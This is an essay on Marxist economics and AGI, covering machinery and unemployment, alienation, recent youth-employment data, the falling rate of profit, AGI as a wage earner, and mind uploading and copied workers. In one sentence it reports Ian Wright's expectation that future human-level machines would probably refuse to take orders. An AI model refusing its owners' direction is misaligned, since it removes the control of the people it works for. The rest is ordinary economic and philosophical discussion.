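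### Machinery as a weapon

Ten years later, in *Capital Volume One*, Marx called machinery the most powerful weapon employers have against strikes. James Nasmyth, who invented the steam hammer, told a commission about the self-acting tools he had introduced after the engineers' strikes of 1851. Boys could supervise them, and Nasmyth cut his adult workforce from 1,500 to 750 and made considerably more profit. Marx also reported that the United Kingdom's cotton industry added about 1.6 million spindles between 1861 and 1868 and lost about 50,000 workers.

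Many economists of the time argued that machines always release enough capital to employ the workers they displace. Marx replied with the example of a carpet factory that spends £3,000 a year on materials and £3,000 on 100 workers. The owner dismisses 50 of them and spends their £1,500 of wages on machinery. Total spending is still £6,000, so no capital is left to rehire them. If the machines had cost only £1,000, the remaining £500 could have employed about 16 of the 50, or fewer, because some of it would have had to buy materials.

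Marx did not conclude that machines always reduce employment overall. If power looms produce four times as much cloth, weaving mills need four times as much yarn, and yarn makers may hire more workers. But these jobs depend on new investment, and the dismissed weavers may not get them.

Marx also distinguished machinery itself, which shortens working hours and lightens labour, from its use by capital, which lengthens the hours and makes the work more intense. Economists agreed that machinery itself did not cause the harm, and concluded that the harm was not real. Marx compared them to the murderer Bill Sikes in *Oliver Twist*, whom he imagined blaming the knife for a cut throat and warning the jury that without knives there would be no surgery. The comparison suits arguments about AI quite well, because a person can want the technology and still object to what its owners do with it.

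Marx's own evidence blurs his distinction between machines and the way capitalists use them. He thought one could write a whole history of inventions made since 1830 solely to arm capital against workers' revolts. If owners choose which machines engineers build, a society that took those machines into common ownership would inherit equipment designed to replace or control people, and some of it might be of little use to workers who wanted more interesting jobs.

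### Does freedom begin where work ends?

Near the end of *Capital Vol. III*, which Engels published in 1894 from Marx's manuscripts, Marx distinguishes the realm of necessity from the realm of freedom. The realm of necessity is the work people must do to maintain themselves, which he thought would exist under every mode of production. People can be free within it only in a limited sense, by controlling production together instead of being controlled by it, and by doing the work with the least effort and in conditions worthy of human beings. The realm of freedom lies beyond this work, where people develop their abilities as an end in itself. Its basic prerequisite is a shorter working day.

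In the manuscripts of 1844, Marx treated making things as distinctively human. If work is a human need, liberation should mean better work. But in the third volume of *Capital*, published in 1894, Marx wrote that freedom starts where necessary work stops, which implies that liberation should mean less work. As long as machines still need people, a society can pursue both aims by improving jobs and shortening hours. AGI might force a choice, because a machine that removed all necessary work would achieve the aim in *Capital* but might also remove something Marx valued in 1844.

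In the Grundrisse, Marx tried to reconcile the human need for work with freedom from it. He rejected the French socialist Charles Fourier's hope that work could be made into play, writing that "Labour cannot become play". But he added that free time changes people, who then return to production as different persons and apply what they have learned there. He thought people need demanding activity rather than a job. Someone who spends five years building a boat or learning to compose can meet that need in the realm of freedom, without an employer.

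This answers most of the worry but not all of it. Part of a chairmaker's satisfaction comes from knowing that somebody needs the chair. If a machine makes a better one at almost no cost, the chairmaker can still enjoy the craft, as chess players still enjoy chess although computers beat them. A nurse or a builder may find that harder, because much of the point of their work is being useful to others. Common ownership would not make their work needed again, so Marxists who rely on the 1844 manuscripts have a problem with AGI under communism as well as under capitalism.

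Other Marxists doubt that liberation has to wait for such machines. In *Automation and the Future of Work* (2020), the economic historian Aaron Benanav starts from the division between necessity and freedom and argues that a society could reach abundance by sharing out the necessary work, so that everyone does a little of it and has the rest of their time free. His proposal would bring the end of toil fairly close without AGI, but it depends on people agreeing who does the unpleasant jobs, a question that might be easier to settle with machines.

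AGI would also leave open who controls production. Somebody would have to choose between making more chairs and building more hospitals, even if neither required human labor. Marx wanted the producers to decide this together. If the owners of the machines decided, or people left the decision to the machines, everyone else would still be subject to a production process they didn't control.

### Alienation without a job

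A former chairmaker with no job might receive enough food, housing and money each month from the output of machines that other people own. Marx's four aspects of alienation, from the product, the activity, species-being and other people, would apply to her very unevenly.

A person who no longer has to work and lives on a payment instead is free of alienation from the activity of work, because nobody sets her pace or decides how she spends the morning. Marxists should admit that this is a real gain, but it lasts only as long as the payment is unconditional. If an owner or an official demands hours of community service in return, this alienation comes back.

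Alienation from the product remains in a changed form. A person without work under AGI makes no chairs for an owner to take away. But the machines contain the knowledge of earlier workers, perhaps including hers, and her life depends on them even though other people own them. She also lacks the link a wage worker could see between her own effort and her claim on the product.

Someone who no longer has to work under AGI may become less alienated from her species-being, or more. She can make things as beautifully as she likes, but Marx thought that people are distinctive because they reshape their world consciously, and she has no part in deciding what society makes. Much would depend on whether she has friends, schools and workshops, or only a screen and a flat.

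Her relations with other people improve in one respect, since she no longer competes with her neighbours for work, but her relation to the owners gets worse. The old factory owner took part of her labour but needed her to come back the next day. The new owners need nothing from her, so her payment depends on their goodwill or on a law they have reason to oppose.

One could reply that retired people already live like this, and few of them seem oppressed by it. They depend on what others produce and cannot strike, but they are protected by a legal right to a pension and enough votes to defend it. Their case shows that a dependable, unconditional claim on what others produce can remove much of the harm without common ownership. Much would still depend on politics, because pensioners rely on a state that taxes a large working population, while this chairmaker would rely on one that had to tax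 a few very powerful companies.

### Marx and Ricardo on displaced workers

In *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?*, Liu (2025) finds that David Ricardo, the English economist from whom Marx took much of his theory, feared lasting technological unemployment more than Marx did.

Ricardo at first thought that machinery benefited every class, but he changed his mind. He distinguished a country's net income, which is profits and rents, from its gross income, which also includes wages. A new machine can raise net income while lowering gross income. He concluded that workers who feared machines were not simply prejudiced. He thought some things might create jobs, such as rich people hiring more servants, or a war. He also thought that a country that held back machinery would lose capital to countries that did not.

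In Liu's reading of Marx, displaced workers join an industrial reserve army, the pool of people without secure jobs whose competition holds wages down. Hunger makes them sell their labour-power cheaply, so owners find uses for it and have less reason to buy expensive robots, which slows automation. Some displaced workers may never recover, but overall employment can stay high. Liu therefore expects no workless future under capitalism, and thinks people can escape wage labour only by moving beyond capitalism.

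This holds for the automation that Marx knew but much less well for AGI. Liu notes that human employment kept growing in the 1920s while farmers replaced horses with tractors, and infers that human labour is far more versatile than that of horses. But a machine that could do nearly all intellectual work would match much of that versatility. In the chair factory, the machine costs £30 a day and the worker needs £80 to live. Workers could win their jobs back by accepting less than £30, but they could not live on it, so the reserve army could no longer make people worth hiring by holding down wages. Manual jobs would last until robots became cheap as well. Marx held that only living labour creates new value, which raises the question of where profits would come from, but the chairmakers would lose their jobs long before that question was settled.

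If AGI arrived, then, Ricardo would probably be the better guide. His remedy also shows that employment is not the same as freedom. Liu suggests that the owners of AI companies could support people for the owners' entertainment or pleasure, much as Ricardo's landlords kept servants. These people would have an income, and perhaps a job, but would be only about as free as those servants were.

### Weak growth or automation?

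Benanav doubts that automation explains the poor jobs people already have, as does Jason Smith in *Smart Machines and Service Work* (2020). Both blame weak growth. Employment grows at roughly the rate of output growth minus the rate at which output per worker grows. If an industry's output grows by 5% a year and its output per worker by 4%, it adds about 1% more jobs each year. If output growth then falls to 1% and productivity growth to 2%, the industry loses about 1% of its jobs a year, even though productivity is growing half as fast.

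Benanav thinks something like this happened to manufacturing from the 1970s, as more countries built factories than the world market could absorb. People without savings could not stay unemployed for long, so they took insecure, badly paid jobs, many of them in services. Smith adds that productivity in services has grown slowly, which is hard to explain if machines are rapidly replacing service workers. Liu cites both to argue that cheap labour gives firms less reason to automate.

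Neither book anticipated ChatGPT, and the employment evidence from 2026 only partly supports their argument. The most detailed study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), used monthly payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million American employees and found no sign of widespread displacement. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

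Among workers aged 22 to 25, by contrast, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed group was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace, up from a 15% shortfall a year earlier. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing existing staff, and the decline was concentrated in jobs where people use AI to replace tasks. Base pay had not adjusted much, which counts against a simple version of the reserve army argument, in which wages should fall.

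Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, part of it opened before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap. A general slump does not easily explain it either, since a slump would not especially affect young workers in jobs that AI can automate.

The evidence from France is thinner. Genre and Parpais report that, in a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms, two-thirds of those with 20 or more employees used generative AI at the start of 2026, mainly in support functions. Firms expected a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) found a slowdown in young people's employment but could not determine AI's total effect. It also noted that some firms blame AI for redundancies they make for other reasons.

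The Canadian evidence fits Benanav and Smith's account best. According to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*, Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI caused the fall in youth hiring, and employers also hired fewer young people for jobs with little exposure to AI. The agency's earlier study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that employment generally grew up to December 2025, regardless of how exposed jobs were to AI. In *The Weakest Link*, the Centre for the Study of Living Standards attributes part of the weakness in the youth labour market to the slowing economy. The Bank of Canada does find that the risk of unemployment in highly exposed occupations has risen since 2019, mainly because people who lose a job there take longer to find another, but that rise began before generative AI.

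Weak growth therefore seems to explain much of the Canadian decline, and automation plausibly caused at least some of the American gap. Neither set of figures shows that employers have stopped needing workers in general. Benanav and Smith make a good case about the decades before 2020, but they inferred it from slow productivity growth, and that premise would no longer hold if a machine raised productivity quickly.

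## Could capitalism survive without human workers?

In Marx's theory, a single firm could dismiss all its workers and still make a profit, but if every firm did so, there would be no surplus value for owners to take, because only living labour adds new value. Some Marxists therefore expect AGI to end capitalism, while others think AGI could fill the worker's role so completely that capitalism would continue without human beings. Critics of the labour theory of value reply that the problem comes from Marx's definition of value and would not affect actual owners.

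### Why machines add no value in Marx's theory

Marx held that machines only pass on the value they already have, so in his account the chair factory's machines add the same £400 a day whether they help to make 40 chairs or 400. He accepted that better machines give society more chairs, but he counted the extra chairs as more wealth, meaning useful things, and not as more value.

In *Machinery and Modern Industry*, a chapter of his study guide to *Capital*, Harry Cleaver says it is misleading to speak of a "transference" of value from machines to products. If a machine makes a chair, for example, nothing passes from the machine into the chair. Society has to spend labour replacing worn-out machines, so the total labour needed to make a chair includes a share of that work.

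A machine can cost less than the work it replaces, just as a worker's wage is less than the value the worker adds in a day. Suppose a machine costs £30 a day and does the job of a chair-maker who adds £160 of value. Marx accepted that the first owner to install it would make an extra profit, because the price of chairs would still reflect the older, slower method. Other owners then buy the same machine and undercut one another until the price reflects the smaller amount of labour now needed, and the extra profit disappears. Marx thought competition would not close the gap between the wage and the value a worker adds, because people who own no workshop have to sell their labour-power for roughly what it costs them to live. His theory of profit depends on this difference between machines and workers.

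### The falling rate of profit

Owners compare their profit with everything they spend, so the rate of profit is s/(c+v), where s is surplus value, c is spending on machines and materials, and v is wages. In the *Grundrisse*, Marx noted that surplus value always looks smaller when an owner measures it this way. If a workshop owner spends £80 on machines and materials and £20 on wages, and the workers add £40 of new value, the surplus value is £20. That is 100% of the wages but only 20% of total spending.

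This workshop makes 12 stools, which sell at their value of £10 each. The owner then finds a method that makes 30 stools with a quarter of the living labour, for £95 in machines and materials and £5 in wages. The outlay is still £100, so the first owner to adopt the method can sell them at £9 each for £270 and make a profit of £170. Once every workshop has adopted it, the 30 stools represent £95 of dead labour and £10 of living labour, or £3.50 a stool. The surplus is now £5 and the rate of profit is 5%, a quarter of what it was, even though each owner acted sensibly in adopting the method.

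| | c | v | s | Rate of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new method | £80 | £20 | £20 | 20% |
| Living labour falls to a quarter | £95 | £5 | £5 | 5% |
| The same, with no wages at all | £95 | £0 | £10 | 10.5% |
| The same as the 5% case, with cheap machines | £20 | £5 | £5 | 20% |
| No living labour | any amount | £0 | £0 | 0% |

Lower wages cannot make up the loss, because even if the workers were unpaid, the surplus could not exceed the £10 of new value they add, which is about 10.5% of £95. Cheaper machines can restore the rate of profit. If c falls to £20, the rate returns to 20%, although the surplus is still only £5. Marx listed cheaper machinery among the forces that counteract the fall in the rate, and AI could strengthen that force by reducing the labour needed to design and build machines. The rate of profit can therefore be high or low when automation is very high.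 Only the result in the bottom row does not depend on what machines cost.

The Japanese economist Nobuo Okishio raised a harder objection in 1961. He proved that if owners adopt only methods that cut their costs at current prices, and wages still buy workers the same goods, the general rate of profit cannot fall once prices have settled. In the stool example, the new method would also make the workers' own furniture cheaper, and perhaps the machines, and these savings would raise the rate again. Some Marxists reply that owners bought their machines at the old, higher prices, so the return on what they spent can still fall. Because Okishio's method calculates profit from physical quantities and prices, without Marx's idea of value, it also gives a positive rate of profit in an economy with no workers, which contradicts the bottom row of the table.

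### A model in which profit tends to zero

In *AGI and the Limits of Value Production*, the computer scientist Zichen Song (2026) extends this arithmetic over time, assuming that only living labour creates new value. Workers begin by doing 100 units of work, and the total amount of work to be done, by people or machines, grows by 1% each period. Each unit of wages always yields 1.2 units of surplus value, and older machines and buildings cost a fixed 40 units.

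AGI becomes steadily more capable, so the share of tasks it could perform rises towards 100% and the cost of replacing a worker falls. Firms do not replace workers as soon as this becomes technically possible. They move slowly at first and speed up when the machine costs less than the wage. At any moment the rate of profit is

r = e·w·(1−α)·L / [c₀ + m·α·L + w·(1−α)·L]

where α is the share of work that firms have handed to AGI, L the total amount of work, w the wage, e the surplus per unit of wages, m the cost of replacing one unit of labour and c₀ the cost of the older equipment. The top line is the surplus value that the remaining workers produce. The bottom line is everything the owners have spent.

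| Period | What has happened | Share of work done by AGI | Living labour | Surplus value | Rate of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | 0% | 100 | 120 | 86% |
| 26 | AGI still costs more than a worker | 0.15% | 130 | 156 | 92% |
| 31 | AGI costs the same as a worker | 16% | 114 | 137 | 78% |
| 40 | AGI could do 99% of the work | 88% | 18 | 22 | 25% |
| 49 | AGI does 99% of the work | 99% | 1.6 | 2.0 | 4.6% |
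| 59 | End | 99.9% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3% |

The rate rises at first because more people work with the same old equipment. The periods do not correspond to years, and Song did not fit the numbers to any real economy, so the table illustrates a mechanism and is not a forecast.

Song also derives the condition under which human work shrinks. If each year firms hand over to AGI 10% of the work that people still do, the total amount of work has to grow by at least 10% a year to keep people as busy as before. This part of the model doesn't depend on Marx's theory of value, so a mainstream economist could accept it.

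The fall in the rate of profit depends heavily on holding the cost of equipment fixed at 40 units. By the end, wages and AGI together cost about 0.11, so equipment makes up almost the whole outlay. If its cost had also fallen to nothing, the same equation would give a final rate of about 120%, not 0.3%. A fixed cost is hard to defend, because an AGI that could do nearly all work would presumably make factories and power stations cheaper to build as well. In either case, the amount of surplus value falls to about one nine-hundredth of its starting level. If equipment costs also fell to nothing, owners would earn a high percentage on a tiny outlay, with both profit and outlay measured in labour time.

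Song does not think AGI must cause this crisis, and recommends phasing in the technology, subsidising wages, retraining workers and creating new kinds of jobs, partly to "sustain surplus-value generation". These are odd recommendations to base on Marx's theory, because the government would keep people at work so that owners could continue to exploit them.

### How automated firms could still be profitable

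Investors in AI expect higher profits, and the economist Branko Milanovic thinks Marx's theory can explain why they may be right for a time. His 2026 essay *Artificial intelligence and future of capitalism*, which Jacobin also published that July as *What Marx Can Tell Us About Artificial Intelligence*, compares Marxist and mainstream views. He accepts that fully automating the whole economy would reduce the rate of profit to zero, an idea he credits to the early 20th-century Marxists Rosa Luxemburg and Henryk Grossman. But he expects automation in some industries to increase demand for work that people do better than machines or that customers prefer a person to do, such as nursing, bartending, coaching, top-level cooking and ice-skating.

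Milanovic gives no figures, but an example shows how this could work. Suppose automated firms spend £100 on machines and employ nobody, while care firms spend £20 on equipment and £80 on wages, and their workers produce £80 of surplus value. If both sold their output at its value, the care firms would make a profit of 80% and the automated firms nothing. Owners would therefore move money from automation into care until both earned the same rate. The £80 of surplus would then be shared across £200 of spending, so each would earn 40%. The automated firms would sell output worth £100 for £140, and the care firms would sell output worth £180 for £140. In Marx's theory, the automated firms' £40 profit would come entirely from the care workers' surplus value.

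Marx imagined a capitalist who employs no workers. An article on the Marxism Research Network site treats this as an extreme hypothesis, arguing that living labour has never left production and has only changed form, from material to immaterial and then digital work. This is a fair description of the past two centuries, but a weaker forecast of what would happen if a machine could do all these kinds of work.

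Milanovic's argument therefore depends on how large the human sector remains. If automated firms spent £190 and care firms spent only £10, including £8 on wages that yielded £8 of surplus, the common rate of profit would fall to 4%. He is optimistic about demand for human work, since he doubts that an AI-generated skater would ever be as popular as a human one. A reader who commented on his essay doubted that this preference would last, because people who grow up with AI-generated writing, music and performance may never learn to value the human kind more highly. Demand could then shrink from one generation to the next.

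According to Milanovic, mainstream economists would reach the same conclusion by different reasoning. In an economy without workers, no one would earn wages, so it is unclear who would buy the goods. Without buyers there would be no profit, unless the government gave a great deal of money to people who do not work.

Nicolas Villarreal, who had considered in Cosmonaut's *Artificial Intelligence, Universal Machines, and Killing Bourgeois Dreams* (2023) whether an "artificial universal machine" would require changes to Marx's theory, answered this argument in another comment. He cited the Polish economist Michał Kalecki, who showed that total profits equal what owners invest plus what they consume. If owners spend £60 billion a year on new machines and £40 billion on yachts and other luxuries, their firms make £100 billion in profit, even if nobody earns a wage. Villarreal expected a slump when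 mass spending disappeared, followed by a new balance in which owners sold to one another.

Kalecki's result refutes the claim that profits must vanish for lack of customers. Owners would not need workers to buy their products, though they could still cause a recession by spending less, as they can now. A strict Marxist could reply that these profits would be money with no value behind it, which leaves the question of whether machines create value.

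### Human creativity or market competition

Two writers in the Marxist magazine Cosmonaut defend the view that machines create no value, but their arguments are incompatible. In *Why Machines Don't Create Value* (2021), Ian Wright presents a case that is difficult for his own side to explain. He imagines a taxi driver hidden inside a box, whose passengers speak their destination and pay by card. The company then replaces the driver with a robot that drives identically and costs the same as the driver's wage. Passengers notice no difference and the company's profit stays the same, so if the driver was the source of the profit before, the robot seems to be its source now.

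Wright rejects most of the usual Marxist answers. Some Marxists say that value is a social relation between people. Wright accepts this, but he thinks it only repeats the theory that the robot example puts in doubt. Others say that workers can go on strike. He replies that machines also stop when they break down, and that a strike explains only why workers sometimes produce no value. Marx contrasted architects, who plan a building in their heads, with bees, who do not, but Wright considers this irrelevant to profit because it makes no difference to the customer how a driver found the right turning. He also rejects the answer that people build the machines, because they have always used older machines to do it.

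His own answer is that Marx was explaining changes in profit, whereas the test compares two static situations. He imagines that Uber has switched to robots, that Lyft still employs people, and that demand then grows for home delivery of restaurant meals. Lyft's drivers notice and start carrying food between rides, while Uber's robots keep driving taxis, so Lyft becomes more profitable than Uber. Wright's "causal powers thesis" is that people can always find ways to work harder or smarter, while a machine can do only what its makers built it to do.

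Wright admits the difference may not last. A future robot might also spot the market for food deliveries, and he would call it "hybrid capital", which could produce surplus value until it became obsolete. In the far future he expects machines with all human abilities, though he thinks they would probably refuse to take orders. Wright published this about a year before ChatGPT appeared. Firms can now give an AI system their sales figures and ask it to propose new services, so by his own criterion some machines may already be on the way to creating value, and his defence gets weaker as AI improves.

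Peter Ross (2023) targets this weakness in *The Relevance of Marx's Value Theory in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* by asking whether Wright would call ChatGPT a source of value. Ross thinks that Wright has confused profit with output. Albert Einstein worked out special relativity in his spare time while employed at a patent office. His discovery eventually transformed production, but in Marx's terms only his paid work at the office contributed to profit. Ross also points out that enslaved people have the same creative powers as everyone else, yet Marx held that they produce no surplus value. On Ross's reading, Marx's theory concerns wage labour under capitalism, not human ingenuity.

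Ross argues that machines, as commodities, cannot bring lasting profit. If a robot produced goods worth more than the robot itself cost, investors would build more robots until the falling price of the goods eliminated the difference. He then imagines a robot that reproduces itself. It works ten hours a day, spending four on its own maintenance and reproduction and six making a widget. Since nobody has to pay for the robot, competition among owners drives the price of the widget to zero, leaving them with plenty of widgets but no profit. An owner with a monopoly could charge whatever the widget would cost to make by other means, but Ross thinks this extra profit would come at the expense of other capitalists.

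Ross's defence is stronger than Wright's in one respect, because it works equally well however intelligent the robots are. But it proves less than he thinks. In Marx's own account, investors stop moving into an industry once its rate of profit falls to the average. Competition therefore explains why robot owners would earn no more than other owners, but not why the average would be zero in an economy of robots. For that, Ross needs the labour theory of value, which he says he is not trying to prove.

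His widget also costs nothing only because the robot needs no scarce land, metal or energy. If it needed them, their owners would charge for them.

### Could an AGI sell its labour-power?

Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff argue in *Inhuman Power* (2019) that an AGI might have labour-power of its own, in which case capitalism could do without human beings. Kjøsen had earlier taken the orthodox position, that even sophisticated robots are dead labour, in a paper about androids in science fiction. Socialist Studies' *The Night Shift* cites that paper with approval on this point. In the book, he and his co-authors consider what would have to happen for a machine to stop being dead labour.

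They start from Marx's contrast between people, who reflect on what they make and can do almost any kind of work, and working animals, which he classed with machines as fixed capital. According to non.copyriot's *Marxism and Artificial Intelligence*, a long review of the book, the three authors think Marx drew this line too sharply, because animals are more intelligent than he supposed and machines have begun to do things that people would call creative. Their example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go in 2016. It played moves that nobody had seen before, which people would have praised as intuitive and creative in a human player. Khreiche (2020), in *Book Review*, finds the example a striking challenge to the idea that only people are creative.

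The authors do not conclude that AlphaGo performs labour in Marx's sense. A chairmaker who loses her job can learn to drive a taxi, but a Go program cannot learn plumbing. An AGI could switch jobs in this way by definition. It might not need to be conscious to do so, if intelligence is possible without consciousness. If labour-power is a general capacity for any kind of work, an AGI would seem to have it.

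But ability alone would not make an AGI a source of value. The review rejects the argument that AGIs would create value because they labour and labour creates value. A firm that bought an AGI would own it as equipment, and in Marx's theory equipment only passes on its cost. Marx described wage workers as free in a double sense. They are free to sell their labour-power because it belongs to them, and they are "free" of any other means of making a living, so they have to sell it.

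An AGI would therefore need to become a legal person who could sign a contract. It would also need things it could not provide for itself, such as electricity and computing power. If it had to buy these, it would have to earn a wage, compete for jobs with people and other AGIs, and keep its software up to date to stay employable. It would then count as variable capital, and its employer could exploit it. The same book thus contains both a Marxist account of why machines create no value and the conditions under which one might.

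Suppose an AGI in the chair factory can do a day's work that would add £160 of value if a person did it, and that its electricity and computing cost £30 a day. If the factory owns the AGI, the AGI adds £30 to the value of the day's chairs. If the AGI is a legal person who works for a wage of £30, it adds £160, of which £130 is surplus value. This is strange because the machine and the chairs are the same in both cases, and only the AGI's legal status differs.

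Marxists who regard value as a social relation can accept this result, because they don't think value is a physical property of the work. Other readers may suspect that a theory with this consequence only describes a way of keeping accounts. The argument also depends on somebody having a reason to give an AGI its freedom. An owner who already pays only £30 a day for the machine gains nothing by turning it into an employee who might ask for more. At present AI companies own their models and charge customers for using them, which is closer to hiring out a machine than to employing a worker.

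This scenario is therefore possible in principle, but there is no obvious route to it. An AGI might win its rights by demanding them, or a government might grant them out of concern for its welfare. In either case capitalism would have a new working class, and people would become what the book, in a phrase Khreiche quotes, calls "outdated hardware unsuitable for running the inverted world of capital". The book also suggests that software could replace the owners, as trading programs on the stock market already do to some extent.

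Dyer-Witheford describes a less exotic path to a similar end. In *Dyer-Witheford*, an interview with DigiLabour from August 2019, he warned those who hope that AI will free people from capital that it may instead free capital from people. Unlike the philosopher Nick Land, he does not welcome this prospect. In *The Rise of AI-Capitalism*, an interview published by Justie the following year, he called the likely loss of jobs a "slow tsunami". He expected waves of unemployment to arrive with each financial crisis, and the remaining workers to become ever easier to replace, until they were "a labor force without force". He thought this might take centuries and at the time considered AGI far off, but his point about power does not depend on AGI being a legal person or on the labour theory of value.

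### Profit from ownership alone

Most economists reject the labour theory of value and see no puzzle in a profitable economy without workers. For example, if 100 robots wear out over a year while building 110 new ones, their owner ends the year with 10% more robots. Nobody has worked, and the gain exists whether or not anyone measures it in labour time. Competitors who copy the robots cannot remove it, because they too must wait a year and will get only 110 robots for every 100.

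If land, energy or minerals ran short, their owners could charge for them and take part of the gain. The robot owners might earn less, but someone would receive an income simply by owning something scarce.

Wright partly concedes this objection. He agrees with critics that economists could count costs in oil, corn or energy as easily as in labour, and could speak of "surplus oil value". That is why he looked for something special about human beings. Ross would answer that the extra ten robots are a surplus product, not surplus value, because nobody exploited a wage worker to get them. This is correct in Marx's terms, but an owner who can exchange the ten robots for land or another owner's yacht has made a profit in the ordinary sense and has reason to keep investing.

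The prediction that capitalism will break down without human workers depends on the labour theory of value, so people who reject that theory have no reason to believe it. The Belgian Marxist Ernest Mandel called full automation "the absolute inner limit of the capitalist mode of production". He thought capitalists would resist automation before reaching that limit. Ross replies that competition would push firms to automate anyway, which is probably right, since each firm gains by automating first. If the critics of the labour theory are also right, firms could automate fully and still make profits.

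The Marxist argument about ownership does not depend on the labour theory of value. In the robot economy, the 10% goes to whoever owns the robots, and everyone else has to live on what the owners or the government give them. John Roemer traced exploitation to the unequal ownership of productive property, which could be robots as well as looms. But the owners would no longer be living off other people's work. People without robots would object to being shut out of ownership, a complaint closer to a landless peasant's than to an underpaid chairmaker's.

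A second point that holds up is that Marx defined capitalism by wage labour. A society of robot owners and their dependants would therefore not be capitalist in his sense, even if it kept its banks, patents and stock exchange. On that definition, capitalism cannot survive without workers. This is a claim about classification, and the dependants would still face a small class of owners.

Marx also gave a political reason to doubt that capitalism could survive without workers. In a passage that Ross quotes from the third volume of *Capital*, he wrote that a technology which reduced the total number of workers would bring about a revolution, since it would "put the bulk of the population out of the running". This argument doesn't depend on the labour theory of value, because people with no job and no property might rebel even if that theory is false. But people who have lost their jobs cannot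 strike, and well-fed people may not want to rebel. If the owners can live off their machines, their land and one another's spending, capitalism without workers might last for a long time, and it would end only if the people it had shut out found another way to force the owners to share.

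## What do Marxists object to in mind uploading and indefinite lifespan?

Some Marxists fear that technology, mainly mind uploading, will make people useful to owners at every moment, even when they rest. A fully automated economy, by contrast, would leave its owners with no use for most people. The objections to indefinite lifespan are more about who would get the extra years and what they would do with them. Nobody has yet uploaded a mind or stopped a person from ageing. Critics often seem to attack a technology when their real target is the company that would own it, so it helps to ask whether each objection would still hold if everyone owned the technology together.

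### From the workshop to the uploaded mind

Lachlan Ross's *Transhumanism As the Evolution of the Real Subsumption of Labour Under Capital* (2021) gives a detailed Marxist account of uploading. Ross traces "subsumption", Marx's word for the way owners bring work under the control of capital, from the workshop to the uploaded mind.

In formal subsumption, owners take over work that people already do and leave the method largely unchanged. A merchant lends money to a chairmaker, later hires him, and then gathers many chairmakers under one roof. The simplest way to gain more from them is to lengthen the day. If it takes four hours of labour to produce what a worker needs to live on, an eight-hour day yields four unpaid hours and a twelve-hour day yields eight.

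Laws that limited working hours made this harder. Ross dates the full turn to machinery to the 1860s, when owners in the leading industrial countries had to obey such laws after resisting them for about sixty years. This began real subsumption, in which owners replace the old way of working with one designed for profit. Machines also make food, clothing and furniture cheaper. If the goods a worker lives on then take only two hours to produce, the owner gets six unpaid hours out of the same eight-hour day.

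To explain how capital captures leisure, Ross draws on the philosophers Michael Hardt and Antonio Negri, who hold that capital now subsumes society as a whole. Workers in rich countries won higher wages in the 20th century, and owners found ways to profit from what workers did in their free time. Television and radio stations sold their audiences to advertisers, and social media companies make money from what users reveal about themselves. Ross points out that factory owners kept tools away from workers who did not produce a surplus, while people today take the tools to the dinner table and to bed, and sometimes pay to use them.

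Illness, time offline and death still limit what owners can get from a person, and Ross suggests that transhumanists would remove these last limits. Tiny robots in the body would come first. Later, people who already spent most of their lives online would leave their bodies for what he calls "the virtual factory of fun". They would live in a state of "constant unremunerated value creation", and would enjoy it too much to resist. Ross calls this literal subsumption because capital would absorb people, whereas in the capitalism without humans that Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff describe, capital would leave people behind.

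Lachlan Ross says that he argues this last part "admittedly rather speculatively", and he holds that nobody could digitise a person today. His argument is well supported where it follows Marx's history of the factory, but his account of the capture of leisure is more doubtful. On Peter Ross's reading of Marx, only paid work contributes to profit, so a person scrolling through holiday photographs creates no value for anyone. Lachlan Ross expects the objection that he has stretched the word "value" too far, and replies that value was always "a spooky thing" in Marx, invisible yet present in definite amounts. This reply does not explain how anyone would measure the amount in a chat between friends.

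Advertisers pay to reach people with money to spend, so uploaded people who neither worked nor owned anything would be worthless to them, however long they stayed online. The computer's owner would make more by charging them rent for it or putting them to work, so Ross's fear is more plausible if the factory of fun is also an ordinary workplace.

### What competition would do to a copied worker

The economist Robin Hanson, who is not a Marxist and relies on standard economics, describes such a workplace in *The Age of Em* (2016). An "em", short for emulation, is a computer model of a particular person's brain that thinks and works as that person would. Because anyone with the hardware could copy an em quickly and cheaply, Hanson expects wages to fall close to the cost of running one.

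Suppose a programmer earns $40 an hour and a copy of her mind costs $2 an hour to run (the figures are illustrative, not Hanson's). Employers will prefer the copy at any wage below $40. As long as the wage is above $2, a company that owns the copy profits by running another, and so does a copy who wants to earn more through copies of her own. The new copies undercut the others to find work.

| Hourly wage | Gain from running one more copy for an hour | Yearly pay of a person who works 2,000 hours |
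|---|---|---|
| $40 | $38 | $80,000 |
| $20 | $18 | $40,000 |
| $5 | $3 | $10,000 |
| $2 | nothing | $4,000 |

The wage stops falling at $2, where the copy can just pay for her electricity and hardware. The original programmer has to accept the same wage or leave the trade. Hanson expects ordinary people to live on their investments instead, but that would help only those who have investments.

This result fits Marx's theory, in which wages tend towards the cost of producing labour-power. For the human programmer, this cost includes food, rent, children and years of schooling. For the copy, it includes electricity and a share of a computer but not schooling, because she is already trained. In Marx's terms, her labour-power is worth about $2 an hour.

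If the human programmer earns $40 an hour and adds $60 of value, her employer keeps $20, or 50% of her wage. If a copy counts as a wage worker and also adds $60 an hour but earns $2, her employer keeps $58, or 2,900% of her wage. Marx would expect employers as a class to keep this gain, because in his theory a product's value depends on the labour time needed to make it, which lower wages don't reduce. A mainstream economist would expect competing employers to cut their prices until customers received most of the gain.

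Hanson and Marx also explain low wages differently. Hanson's copies behave as Thomas Malthus thought people did, multiplying until they earn only enough to survive. Marx rejected Malthus's theory of population, and in 1875 he attacked the socialist Ferdinand Lassalle's "iron law of wages" for resting on it. Marx argued that competition from the industrial reserve army keeps wages low. He also thought wages contain a "historical and moral element", because what workers regard as necessary depends partly on where and when they live.

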